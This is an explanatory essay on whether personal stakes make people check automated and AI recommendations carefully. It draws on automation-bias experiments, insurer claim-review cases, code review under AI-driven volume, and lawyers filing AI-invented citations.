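Researchers cannot use aviation records to separate the effect of a pilot's own danger from the effects of other differences between a cockpit and a ground station. Experimenters can try to isolate it by giving people the same task and machine and changing only what they stand to lose. But experimenters are not allowed to put volunteers in real danger, so the stake has usually been some embarrassment or a few cents.

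### Having to justify oneself

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, studied social accountability, the expectation of having to justify oneself to others. Students did a simulated flying task with a computer aid that sometimes overlooked a problem or recommended the wrong action. Some were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Others were accountable only for a narrower part of the job, such as response speed, or for nothing. Those accountable for overall performance or accuracy missed fewer of the problems the aid overlooked and followed fewer of its wrong recommendations. An employer who questions clerks only about their speed should therefore not expect them to check more carefully.

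Skitka's report for NASA, *Automation*, describes a similar task that 80 students did for course credit, with no stake in how well they did. Half of them had an aid that announced 94 of the 100 events that required a response. These students missed an average of 2.44 of the other six events, while students with no aid, who had to watch the gauges themselves, missed 0.18 of the same six. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, which the gauges or the map contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these, and only one student followed none.

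Blind trust in the aid cannot explain this, because Skitka had told the students that the aid could be wrong and that their other instruments were always right. The students also guessed that the aid caught about 81% of events, well below the true figure. The aid was still useful, as students who had it responded correctly to about 89% of events, compared with 84% for those without it. A stake that only made people avoid the aid would therefore have made them perform worse.

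The evidence that accountability helps is weaker for professionals. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of computerised airliners fly simulated scenarios and held some of them accountable for their performance, which made no significant difference. However, pilots who said they felt accountable for how they dealt with the automation double-checked it more often and made fewer errors. An earlier summary of the research, *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996), reports the same pattern among students.

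The researchers did not randomly assign how accountable the pilots felt, so conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. If so, an airline would gain more from hiring such pilots than from threatening the others. Most of the pilots may also have felt accountable before the experiment began, in which case an experimenter could do little to increase that feeling.

*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* is more encouraging. Fifty-two undergraduates identified friends and enemies in simulated combat with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more mistakes, unless they were held accountable. The evidence is thin, with about 13 students for each combination of aid and accountability. Wilkins, in a thesis at Arizona State University, found surprisingly little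 research of this kind, because most studies of accountability look at people dealing with other people.

### Twenty cents with instant feedback

Newer experiments use money as the stake. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people short reasoning puzzles that tempt them towards a wrong answer, and let them consult an AI chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot right on some puzzles and wrong on others. Shaw and Nave call it "cognitive surrender" when people adopt the chatbot's answer with little scrutiny.

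Their third study had 450 online participants. About half received 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they had been right. The rest received neither money nor feedback. When participants consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, those who received money and feedback rejected its answer 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the rest. The money and feedback also made people slightly more likely to follow correct advice (92% compared with 88%), so they made people better at telling good advice from bad, not just more suspicious.

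The feedback alone could have produced this effect. Someone who follows the chatbot and learns a moment later that it was wrong has a reason to doubt it next time, even without being paid for right answers. Separating the two effects would require two more groups, one given only the money and one given only the feedback. The distinction matters for policy because many overseers have a stake but rarely find out how their cases ended.

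Each participant also answered one puzzle without the chatbot, and incentives raised accuracy on those puzzles from 42% to 64%. When the chatbot was available but wrong, incentives raised accuracy from 31% to 46%. The wrong chatbot thus left people 12 percentage points below their unaided accuracy without incentives, and 19 points below it with them. The gap may have widened by chance, since the unaided figures rest on one puzzle per person. But there is no sign in these results that incentives protected people from bad advice, beyond making them better at the puzzles in general.

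A study of time pressure by the same researchers does not fit well with the idea that people follow machines to save effort. In the model described earlier, a reviewer relies on the machine more when checking takes more effort. Shaw and Nave gave some of 485 participants only 30 seconds per puzzle, which cut unaided accuracy from 47% to 33%. But these participants consulted the chatbot no more often than the others (on 50% of puzzles compared with 54%), and they followed its wrong answers about as often (72% compared with 75%). Typing a question takes time, so the deadline also made the chatbot harder to use. A deadline could have a different effect in an office where the computer's answer is already on the screen.

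### Ten cents and the option to decline

An overseer who is unsure can often admit that he does not know and pass the case on, instead of accepting or replacing the machine's answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether AI makes people less willing to admit ignorance. Across five experiments, 3,132 people answered questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers picked details that their AI system nearly always got wrong.

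With no money at stake, access to the AI cut the share of "I don't know" responses from 36% to 6% in one experiment and from 44% to 3% in a repeat. The researchers then offered some participants 10 cents for each right answer, took 10 cents for each wrong one, and paid nothing for declining to answer. When they explained this rule only once, at the start, the payments had no clear effect on how often people declined. In an experiment with 843 people, they repeated the rule at every question. The table gives the results, with the share of wrong answers worked out by subtraction.

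| | "I don't know" | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| No AI, 10 cents at stake | 41% | 27% | 32% |
| AI available, no money at stake | 2% | 11% | 87% |
| AI available, 10 cents at stake | 8% | 16% | 76% |

With a stake, people consulted the AI on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3 and got more answers right. But they lost about 6 cents per question on average, compared with half a cent for people who had the same stake and no AI. They would have lost nothing by declining every question. The results were similar in an experiment with 853 people in which the AI's answer appeared automatically.

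The participants' confidence helps explain why the threat of losing money did not stop them. In the experiment where the researchers measured it, people with AI and money at stake rated their confidence at 74 out of 100, compared with 38 for people with money at stake and no AI. Suppose someone believes that he is right with probability q, gains g if he is, and loses b if he is not. Answering is better than declining only if

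q × g > (1 − q) × b, which means q > b / (g + b).

When the gain and the loss are equal, a participant should answer whenever he is more than 50% sure, whether the sum is 10 cents or $10,000. A participant who was 74% sure expected to gain nearly 5 cents by answering. Answering was sensible given what he believed, but the belief was wrong. A larger sum would give him more reason to look for better evidence, but would not by itself be a reason to decline.

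He would decline to answer when unsure if the loss for a wrong answer were much bigger than the gain for a right one. If a wrong answer loses nine times what a right one gains, he should answer only when he is more than 90% sure. Professional penalties are often lopsided in this way. A doctor can lose a licence over a wrong diagnosis, with no comparable reward for a correct one. The quiz may therefore understate how often a professional would admit to not knowing. In a workplace, admitting this helps only if somebody else can take the case.

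Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that their incentives were modest and that larger or reputational stakes remain untested. Participants may not have fully believed even the small threat, because six wrong answers would have cost them 60 cents, more than the basic fee of 30 pence for taking part. The researchers also did not record whether people looked for the answer elsewhere. Their AI was wrong almost every time, and few employers would keep using such a system for long.

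### Paying people to think for themselves

The reward in those experiments depended on being right. Holstein and colleagues tried something different, a bonus for being right *without the machine's help*. In their model, a bonus of θ makes up for the effort of working alone if

θ = λ / P_H,

because the reviewer collects it only when his own answer is right. If the effort is worth 4 cents to him and he is right 80% of the time, the bonus should be 5 cents. He then has a reason to follow whichever of the two is more accurate. A larger bonus would pay him to work alone even where the machine is better.

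Their 180 participants had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs. They saw the AI's label and its confidence, and could accept the label or choose one themselves. A third earned 6 pence for every correct answer, however they reached it. Another third earned 3 pence, plus a flat bonus of 3 pence if they had chosen the label themselves. For the rest, the bonus was 6 pence but applied only to photographs on which the AI was unsure. Nobody could earn more than £1.80 under any scheme.

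Both bonuses made people much less likely to accept the AI's label without trying. The rate fell from 51% to 13% with the flat bonus and to 20% with the targeted one. But accuracy rose only with the targeted bonus, from 64.3% to 65.3%. With the flat bonus, it fell to 63.2%. The targeted bonus helped most on photographs that people usually classify better than the AI, where accuracy rose from 50% to 57%.

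Participants could also cheat, because the first screen showed the AI's label. They could choose to work alone, enter the same label and collect the bonus. This copying was more common with a bonus, at 45% with the flat bonus and 32% with the targeted one, compared with 17% with no bonus. Some participants described doing this.

The targeted bonus also slowed people down. They finished 23.6 photographs on average, compared with 25.4 under ordinary pay. Multiplying these averages by the accuracy rates gives roughly one fewer wrong answer and one fewer right answer per person than under ordinary pay. That trade is good when a mistake does serious harm, but not when the aim is to sort as many photographs as possible.

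An incentive to check is more effective when checking is easy. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, published by Tech Policy Press, describes a Stanford analysis of AI systems that explain their answers. The explanations reduce over-reliance only under certain conditions, particularly when following the explanation takes less effort than doing the task alone and when people have a real incentive to examine it.

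### Less effort as the machine improves

A stake that makes people check a machine may stop doing so when the machine improves. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, model an employer who can leave a decision to an AI system or to a person who must make an effort to find the right answer. In their model, a reliable AI gives the person little reason to try, so an employer who wants that effort may do better to give the person the final say and spend less on making the AI reliable.

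A better machine can produce worse decisions, as the reviewer's choice from earlier shows. Suppose a reviewer is right 92% of the time when he tries, trying takes 5 cents' worth of effort, and being right is worth 50 cents to him. If the machine is right 80% of the time, trying gains him 6 cents on average, so he tries, and 92% of the decisions are right. If the machine improves to 88%, trying gains him only 2 cents, so he accepts the machine's answers and accuracy drops to 88%. His stake would have to rise above $1.25 for him to try again.

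For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua (2022) hired 181 recruiters to review 44 résumés each and gave some of them recommendations from an AI whose quality he varied at random. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each résumé, were more likely to select the candidate it recommended, and judged the applications less accurately than recruiters with the worse AI. The more experienced recruiters accounted for most of the effect. The experiment varied the AI's quality but not the recruiters' stake, so it leaves open whether a larger reward would have kept up their effort.

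### Radiologists and a month's income

Bernstein and colleagues (2023) came closer to a legal stake in *Can Incorrect Artificial Intelligence Results Impact Radiologists*. Six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up scan. In one session they had no AI. In the others they saw results supposedly from an AI system, and the researchers had deliberately made 12 of these wrong. The researchers told the radiologists before some sessions that the AI results would be saved, and before another that the results would be deleted.

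When the supposed AI missed a patient who needed a scan, the radiologists also missed the patient in 33% of readings if they expected the AI's result to be saved and 27% if they expected it to be deleted. Without AI, they missed such patients in under 3% of readings. When the AI raised a false alarm, they went along with it 86% of the time if they expected the result to be saved and 80.5% if they expected it to be deleted. Only the difference on false alarms was clear enough to rule out chance with much confidence.

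A saved result would show that the radiologist had overruled the computer, which could help a patient's lawyer if the computer turned out to be right. If this worried the radiologists, their legal exposure made them follow the computer more, much as the Polish clerks were safer agreeing with theirs. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla note more generally in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* that accountability can lead to worse decisions when people try to anticipate what others would prefer. But the radiology study was a pilot with six readers, and nobody could have sued them over it.

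The best evidence on larger sums comes from an experiment that did not involve machines. In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023) gave 1,236 university students in Nairobi several kinds of problem that people often get wrong, including the puzzles that Shaw and Nave adapted. Some students earned nothing for right answers, others could earn a normal laboratory payment, and others could earn more than a month's income. Those who could earn the most took 40% longer but did only slightly better or no better.

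The students were evidently willing to try, but extra time does not help people who cannot see where their reasoning went wrong. The result also makes it more likely that the feedback, rather than the 20 cents, produced much of the effect in Shaw and Nave's study, though students in Nairobi and online workers may respond differently to money. Checking a machine can also be easier than solving a puzzle. Skitka's students only had to look at the gauges, and a large reward might well have made them look.

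### From cents to a licence or a life

For many overseers, the real stake is closer to the quiz's than the threat of losing a licence suggests, because a reviewer does not lose his licence every time he makes a mistake. Suppose a licence is worth $1 million in future earnings and one wrong decision in 100,000 leads to its loss. A wrong decision then costs the reviewer $10 on average. If checking a case makes him 5 percentage points more accurate, the check is worth 50 cents to him and may take ten minutes. That is not obviously a stronger incentive than 20 cents for a short puzzle. Reviewers may fear losing their careers more than this arithmetic suggests, but one who has never seen a colleague punished may hardly think about it.

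An airline pilot is in a different position because a fatal crash would kill her too. Neither a quiz nor a simulator reproduces that stake. Mosier and colleagues tested pilots in a simulator, where a crash could not hurt them.

The experiments also differ from real oversight in how often the machine fails. Marcoccia's participants faced an AI that was nearly always wrong, and even Skitka's aid missed 6 events in 100. A reviewer whose machine errs once in 10,000 cases has far fewer errors to catch, so a small stake may increase his checking less than it did in the laboratory. But the experiments may also understate the effect of a stake, because a session of a few minutes leaves no time for careless people to lose their jobs or for careful ones to demand better instruments. The quizzes are therefore decent evidence that a stake in accuracy makes people check somewhat more, but they give little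 indication of how much more people would check if a career or a life were at stake.

A better experiment would recruit people who review cases for a living, such as insurance examiners or radiologists, and have them work for several months with a real AI system that they were free to ignore. Shaw gave similar advice in PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, because researchers can then see who uses the AI and what they ask it, which a ready-made answer on the page would hide. To avoid harming current patients or customers, the researchers could slip in old cases with known outcomes and attach a wrong recommendation to about 1 case in 100.

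Some reviewers would have nothing at stake, some a day's pay and some a month's pay. They would receive the money in advance and lose part of it for each mistake on a planted case, so the loss would be real but leave no one in debt. Half of those with money at stake would be penalized for any wrong decision, and the other half only for wrongly overruling the machine, which is roughly the penalty the Polish clerks feared. The researchers would also choose at random who got feedback. They would record whether reviewers opened the underlying file, how long they spent on it, how many wrong and how many right recommendations they rejected, and how many cases they finished.

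Such a study would have to be large. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 30% in the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers reject, each group would have to see about 290 wrong recommendations. If each reviewer handled 1,000 cases, 10 of them with a planted error, each group would need 29 people, and perhaps twice as many because one person's decisions tend to resemble each other. With ten combinations of stake and feedback, the study would need about 600 professionals. This partly explains why researchers recruit online volunteers instead and pay them ten cents.

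Researchers could not take away licences at random, but legislators sometimes change who is liable for a mistake, at different times in different places. If hospitals on both sides of a border use the same software, a researcher could compare how often their doctors overrule it before and after one side changes its law. The doctors might also respond to the new law by ordering more scans or turning away difficult patients, so the researcher would have to count those too.

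## How volume and cost pressure turn review into signing

An experimenter decides how many cases each volunteer reviews, but in a workplace the number depends on how fast the machine produces cases and how many reviewers the employer will pay for. If cases increase faster than reviewers, the reviewers have less time for each case and may go on approving decisions long after they have stopped checking them.

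### How the check disappears

Suppose a reviewer handles 42 cases in a seven-hour day, or one every ten minutes, and a proper check takes eight minutes. The company then installs software that triples the number of cases, and it increases the number of reviewers by half. Each reviewer now has 84 cases a day, or five minutes per case. The reviewer can check 52 properly and sign the other 32 unread, or skim them all, and in both cases the company can truthfully say that a person approved every decision.

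Overruling the machine usually takes longer than agreeing with it, because the reviewer can accept its decision with one click but may have to write reasons, collect documents and answer a supervisor's questions to reject it. If a careful check takes eight minutes, overruling takes another 30, and the machine is wrong in one case in ten, the average rises to 11 minutes a case. The reviewer also has a reason not to look closely at a doubtful case, because finding a mistake would put him half an hour behind.

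Managers can add to the pressure through what they measure. They can easily count how many cases a reviewer closes or how often he disagrees with the machine, but they would have to redo his work to find out whether he was right. A speed target makes it harder for him to check carefully, and an agreement target penalises him for every mistake he finds, however quickly he finds it. New staff learn from their colleagues that approval is normal, and managers may then take a very high approval rate as proof that the machine is reliable.

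### Nursing-home stays and nH Predict

In June 2019 Frances Walter, who was 85, was recovering from a shattered shoulder in a Wisconsin nursing home. Software called nH Predict, which compares each patient with records of six million others, had estimated that she could leave after 16.6 days. On the 17th day her insurer, Security Health Plan, stopped paying. Ross and Herman (2023), writing for the health news site STAT, reported that she still could not dress herself, go to the bathroom or push a walker without help. She spent her life savings while fighting the denial. More than a year later a federal judge called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative" and ruled that she was owed thousands of dollars.

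The doctor in the loop was a medical director at naviHealth, which made the software and managed nursing-home care for the insurer. Two days before the denial, the director asserted that Walter no longer qualified, citing the 16.6 days.

UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, bought naviHealth in 2020. Internal documents that Ross and Herman obtained show that in 2022 naviHealth set its case managers a target of keeping stays within 3% of the length the software predicted, and that it narrowed the target to less than 1% for 2023. Case managers collected the records, ran the software and recommended whether payment should continue, and a physician made the final decision.

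The 1% target applied to a case manager's patients as a group. If the software predicted a total of 100 days for ten patients, their combined stays could not exceed 101 days. A nursing-home association told the Senate about a patient whose stay nH Predict estimated at 13.2 days, but who needed intravenous medicine for another 16. Those 16 days would use up the whole allowance for about 120 patients with the same estimate, unless others went home early.

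Some patients would go home early, so the target might be a reasonable test of the forecasts across the whole company. It makes much less sense for one case manager. Suppose the software is right on average, but individual stays typically differ by a week from a prediction of 17 days. In a group of 27 patients, chance alone would push the total more than 1% over the prediction about 45% of the time. The manager can't control how fast people heal, so the surest way to meet the target is to discharge patients on the predicted date.

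A naviHealth spokesperson said the target was based on company-wide data, and that supervisors did not apply it to individual patients or judge employees by it alone. Former case managers said they could be disciplined for missing it. One of them, Amber Lynch, said naviHealth fired her for missing her goals, including this one, and for filing documents late.

Workload weakened the check too. One case manager with 27 patients, and 40 in one recent week, said handling them all properly was "impossible". When staff complained that a physician kept overturning their recommendations to continue care, a supervisor told them the physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". The company said that it was unaware of the complaint and that it trained its physicians to read every document in a case.

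Conscience gave these employees a reason to argue for a sick patient, but their jobs gave them a reason to follow the prediction, and their monthly scores measured only whether they followed it.

There was a real efficiency case for the software, because nursing homes had long made money by keeping patients longer than necessary, and many patients are better off at home. Several former employees found the predictions useful and objected only to how managers applied them. UnitedHealth says that naviHealth neither uses the tool to deny care nor gives employees incentives to do so, and that medical directors make those decisions under Medicare's rules.

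The courts have not settled who is right. The family of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old whose coverage ended after about 19 days, sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) recounts that a judge dismissed several claims but let the claims for breach of contract and bad faith proceed. UnitedHealth's documents had promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The case may therefore depend on how much a physician must do for a decision to count as the physician's own.

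The March 2026 order requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents on whether it designed the software to replace physicians, what savings it expected, and how it paid, evaluated and disciplined the staff who made recommendations. UnitedHealth does not have to disclose the source code. It argued that the inquiry rests on a "faulty premise", a question the court left for later. In May, the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) moved the plaintiffs' deadline for expert evidence on a class action to September. According to the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), the two sides were still arguing in August over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence.

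The March order cites a Senate finding that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict, but the increase could reflect the software, the new managers or a stricter policy. *Letter from Ranking Member Blumenthal to UHC* (Blumenthal, 2025) notes that insurers denied giving such tools the final say. Posts on social media claim that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, published in the critic's newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered, traces this figure to the plaintiffs' allegation that about 90% of appeals succeeded, although only 0.2% of patients appealed. In 100,000 denials, that would mean 180 reversals, 20 failed appeals and 99,800 decisions that nobody re-examined.

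### Cigna's hundred hours

ProPublica reported that the insurer Cigna had a system that let its doctors reject claims on medical grounds without opening the patient's file. "We literally click and submit," a former Cigna doctor said, as quoted in Becker's Payer Issues' *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*. Over two months in 2022, doctors used the system to deny more than 300,000 claims, taking an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Public Citizen's *Pro Publica reports that health insurer Cigna doctors denied 300,000 claims* quotes the finding that one medical director denied roughly 60,000 in a month.

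Speed may also have affected their pay. Managed Healthcare Executive summarises a later interview in which Debbie Day, a former Cigna medical director, said that the company logged how long doctors spent on claims and considered their speed when setting raises and bonuses. Cigna said it did not use the scores to track individual doctors, and it denied that an algorithm rejected claims without review. It has also described the system as a simple comparison of billing codes for routine tests that patients have already had. The dispute is still in court, and *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that in October 2026 patients asked a federal court in California to let them sue as a class of 3 million.

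If comparing the codes is as simple as Cigna describes, a computer could perhaps do it alone, and someone could test how often it is wrong. But many states require a medical director to review the patient's file, according to Becker's Payer Issues. If the doctors only clicked, the computer made the decisions and the doctors signed them without that review.

A real check would take minutes. Suppose a doctor needs half a minute to open the file, two minutes to read why the patient had the test, one minute to compare that with the policy, and half a minute to record a reason. At four minutes each, 300,000 claims would take 20,000 hours, or two months of full-time work for more than 60 doctors. If a doctor's time costs $150 an hour, each denial would cost $10 instead of 5 cents. The batch system saves $9.95 a claim because nobody reads the file, so the insurer would have to give up at least part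 of that saving to have a real review.

The insurer could keep most of the saving if doctors read only the one claim in ten where the codes leave the most doubt. That would cut the work to 2,000 hours and the average cost to about $1 a claim. The insurer would then have to say openly that software decides the other nine, and show that it decides them well. The MASAI breast-screening trial similarly cut the number of readings rather than the care taken over each one.

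### Twice as much code

Software companies keep unusually good records of review. A programmer normally submits a change as a *pull request*, which a colleague can examine before the company merges it into the product. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year, with the help of AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines the results using records on 802 of the company's developers.

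By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2. Total pull requests had grown 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share reviewed by any human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that drew a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. By these figures, about nine times as many changes a month had no human review. Automated reviewers filled much of the gap, with their coverage rising from about 19% to 84%.

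The decline seems to come from reviewers having too much to read, whether written by people or AI, rather than from excessive trust in AI. He and colleagues compared changes by the same developer in the same month and found that people were about as likely to review those labelled as AI-written as the others. The labelled changes also took about 20% longer to get from a first review to a merge.

Yet the company's usual signs of trouble hardly changed. It merged 85% of pull requests, compared with 91% before. The share that undid an earlier change fell slightly. Bug fixes, relative to new features, were no more common after AI-written changes than after other changes. Perhaps many of the lost reviews had never caught much, or the automated reviewers caught the same mistakes. If so, D, the extra harm from removing the human reviewer, may have been small enough that the company was right to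 save the time.

He and his colleagues claim only to have found no sudden drop in quality. The merge rate is a poor measure of quality once reviewers have become more lenient, and people undo only the mistakes they notice. The researchers had no data on service failures or on how hard the code will be to maintain. They also studied a single company, which was enthusiastic about AI and did not limit spending on it.

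Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of ordinary changes, and the share was typically 8 percentage points lower for AI-assisted changes. The gap disappears when contributors are weighted differently. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in open-source projects most changes made by a person with AI closed without an explicit review, and that outsiders' changes got less scrutiny than core members' changes. But in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), changes from four of the five AI agents studied drew more comments than human changes, even though projects merged the agents' changes faster.

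Some firms have responded by requiring a more senior signature. The Financial Times reported in March 2026 that Amazon's retail business, after a run of outages, would require junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon disputed how much AI was to blame. A senior engineer may spot more problems, but only with enough time to review the changes. The company that He and colleagues studied had 163 ordinary engineers in its sample and 181 more senior ones. If each ordinary engineer submitted 44 changes a month and a proper review took 20 minutes, each senior engineer would spend about 13 hours a month on reviews. In a firm with one senior engineer for every five juniors, each senior engineer would need more than 70 hours a month, and would probably end up approving changes without properly reviewing them.

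AI agents that ask permission before they act create the same problem for a single user. Anthropic said in March 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of the agent's permission requests. It had reported a month earlier that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, so many had moved from approving each action to monitoring the agent and stepping in when needed. An approval rate alone does not show whether people are paying attention. If 1 request in 1,000 is dangerous, a user who approves 93% of requests at random will approve about 93% of the dangerous ones, while a careful user could have the same overall rate and approve none of them.

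### Lawyers who sign invented citations

Lawyers keep filing citations to cases that an AI system made up, although it takes about a minute to look up whether a cited case exists. A lawyer who signs a court filing is personally responsible for it, and the judge and the opposing side will both read it. This makes lawyers the hardest case for the view that reviewers check work when they have a stake in it.

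Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of decisions that deal with such material. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported 712 decisions in December 2025, about 90% of them from that year. By May 2026 the total had reached 1,398. Vaquill (2026), a software vendor, found 2,184 cases on the list as of 10 October, 1,492 of them in the United States.

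Many of the fines on lawyers in the spring of 2026 were between $1,000 and $2,500. A New York lawyer fined $1,500 said viruses and malware on his computer were to blame. Alabama's supreme court ordered one lawyer to pay $17,200, restricted his filings and referred him to the bar. Georgia's supreme court suspended a prosecutor from appearing before it for six months. It also threw out the trial judge's order in that case, and the database lists the judge alongside the prosecutor.

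Some of these lawyers had used products from established legal publishers and may have assumed those products were safe. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a study in which leading legal research tools hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. At the lower rate, a lawyer who asks ten separate questions has an 84% chance of getting at least one false answer.

Misplaced confidence could explain why the threat of a fine does not work. Suppose a filing cites 20 cases, and looking them all up takes 20 minutes, or $100 of the lawyer's time. If he thinks 1 such filing in 100 contains an invented case, a $2,500 fine costs him $25 on average, and he does not check. If he knew that the true figure was 1 in 10, the expected fine would be $250, and he would check. A bigger penalty could also persuade him, and the damage to his reputation may already be far worse than the fine. But if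 he is certain that the citations are real, no penalty will give him a reason to check.

Time pressure is a weaker excuse here than in insurance. If AI cuts the work on a filing from ten hours to one, the 20 minutes spent checking that the cited cases exist reduce the nine-hour saving by less than 4%. Reading all 20 cases to see whether they support the argument might take the whole nine hours, but a lawyer can check that they exist without reading them.

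The database can't show how often lawyers fail to check, because it leaves out invented citations that nobody noticed, and nobody knows how many filings lawyers have prepared with AI. If Americans had submitted 1.5 million such filings, 1,492 cases would be about 1 in 1,000, and with 15 million it would be about 1 in 10,000. The total tripled in ten months, but that could mean more carelessness, more use of AI or greater suspicion among judges. Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford's law school, published an analysis of the American lawyers on the list with a warning that the data went out of date almost immediately.

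Lawyers who checked because they feared a sanction are also missing from the list, since their filings gave judges nothing to complain about. The cases therefore prove that a personal stake is not enough, but not that it has no effect. Many entries concern people who represented themselves and had no licence to lose, so comparing them with lawyers would be informative if the rate for each group were known. A court system could find out by drawing 1,000 filings at random from each group and looking up every citation. At 20 citations a filing and a minute per citation, that would take about 670 hours, or roughly four months of one clerk's time.

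## Whether a stake made human advisers and persuaders safer

A lawyer who cites invented cases risks a fine of a few thousand dollars, but his client may lose the whole lawsuit. Clients usually cannot judge the advice themselves, so they rely on the lawyer's licence, reputation and conscience to keep him careful and honest. Many people now take the same kind of question to a chatbot, which has none of these to lose. Several academics argue that this removes a safeguard. Their argument has four premises:

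1. Human advisers and persuaders lose something when they mislead people.
2. The prospect of that loss restrains them.
3. A machine that misleads people loses nothing.
4. The firm that deploys the machine does not stand to lose enough to make up the difference.

Andrew Lo, a finance professor at MIT, applies the argument to financial advice. Human advisers who breach their *fiduciary duty*, the legal duty to put the client's interest ahead of one's own, can face fines, lawsuits and sometimes prosecution. Lo says in Vereckey's article *Want to use AI to plan your retirement?* that chatbots that give bad advice "will not go to prison". In Woods (2026), *AI and Financial Agents with MIT CSAIL Professor Andrew W. Lo*, he says that the principle of putting the client first "has no teeth" without such consequences. He says in a CNBC interview excerpted by MIT News that AI clearly has the expertise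 but lacks the ability "to suffer consequences".

Nita Farahany, a law professor at Duke, makes a similar case about health in CAFE's *Your Doctor Has a Fiduciary Duty to You. ChatGPT Doesn’t*. OpenAI says that people ask ChatGPT more than 230 million health questions a week. Farahany warns that trust is moving from accountable institutions to "systems that explicitly refuse accountability". Daniel Solove of George Washington University agrees. In a post for his company, TeachPrivacy, he writes that doctors and therapists have training, licences, legal duties and experience of being human, and that "AI currently has none of these things."

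These comparisons assume a well-regulated human. IBTimes UK's *MIT Professor Warns AI Can Give Financial Advice* notes that many American stockbrokers and insurance agents do not owe their clients a full fiduciary duty. The claims about machines may also need revising. Marks argues in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* that a chatbot can give rise to fiduciary duties through how it presents itself and the trust it builds. The first two premises, though, are about people, and researchers were testing them long before chatbots existed.

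### Why an adviser is not like a pilot

A pilot gains nothing by crashing. An adviser seldom shares the client's loss, and he may earn more from bad advice than from good.

Suppose a client has $50,000 to invest. The adviser can recommend a cheap index fund that pays him nothing or an expensive fund that pays him a $2,000 commission. If he cares only about money, he will recommend the cheap fund only if

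p × L > c

where c is the extra income from the worse advice, L is what he loses if someone catches him, and p is the chance that someone does. If 1 such sale in 500 ends in punishment, L has to exceed $1 million. The client's loss does not appear in the condition at all, just as the size of the disaster did not affect what the fund manager could expect to earn.

For an adviser, p is often small because bad advice is hard to tell from bad luck. An airliner crash is obvious, but a client whose savings grew by 4% a year may never learn that they could have grown by 7%.

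### When the estate agent owns the house

Estate agents offer a good test because they sometimes sell their own homes. They bring the same skills to both kinds of sale, but keep nearly the whole price of their own home and only a small share of a client's. Levitt and Syverson (2008), in *Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed*, found that agents' own homes sold for 3.7% more than clients' homes and stayed on the market 9.5 days longer, after controlling for observed differences between the houses.

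A real estate agent earns more if a client's house sells for more, but the agent's share of the increase is small. Suppose the house would sell for $300,000 today, the total commission is 6%, and the agent personally keeps 1.5% of the price. Holding out for a price 3.7% higher would bring the client about $10,400 after commission, and the agent $167 for another week and a half of phone calls and viewings. The agent does better by persuading the client to accept the first reasonable offer and moving on to the next house.

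Agents' own houses may also be nicer in ways the data miss, or agents may take more care over painting them. Some clients prefer to sell quickly because they have a new job to go to. Even so, agents have a clear incentive to rush clients, and the results fit it well. They support the idea that a large enough stake changes what an expert does, although a client can't give an agent the owner's full stake without transferring ownership of the house.

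### Loans that somebody else will own

A mortgage lender loses money if a borrower defaults, but it can pass most of that risk to investors by selling them the loan. In *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?*, Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2010) looked for the effect of passing on this risk in the American subprime market. Investors there followed a rule of thumb that made them warier of borrowers with credit scores below 620. A borrower with a score of 621 is almost identical to one with 619, but the lender could expect to sell the 621 borrower's loan more easily.

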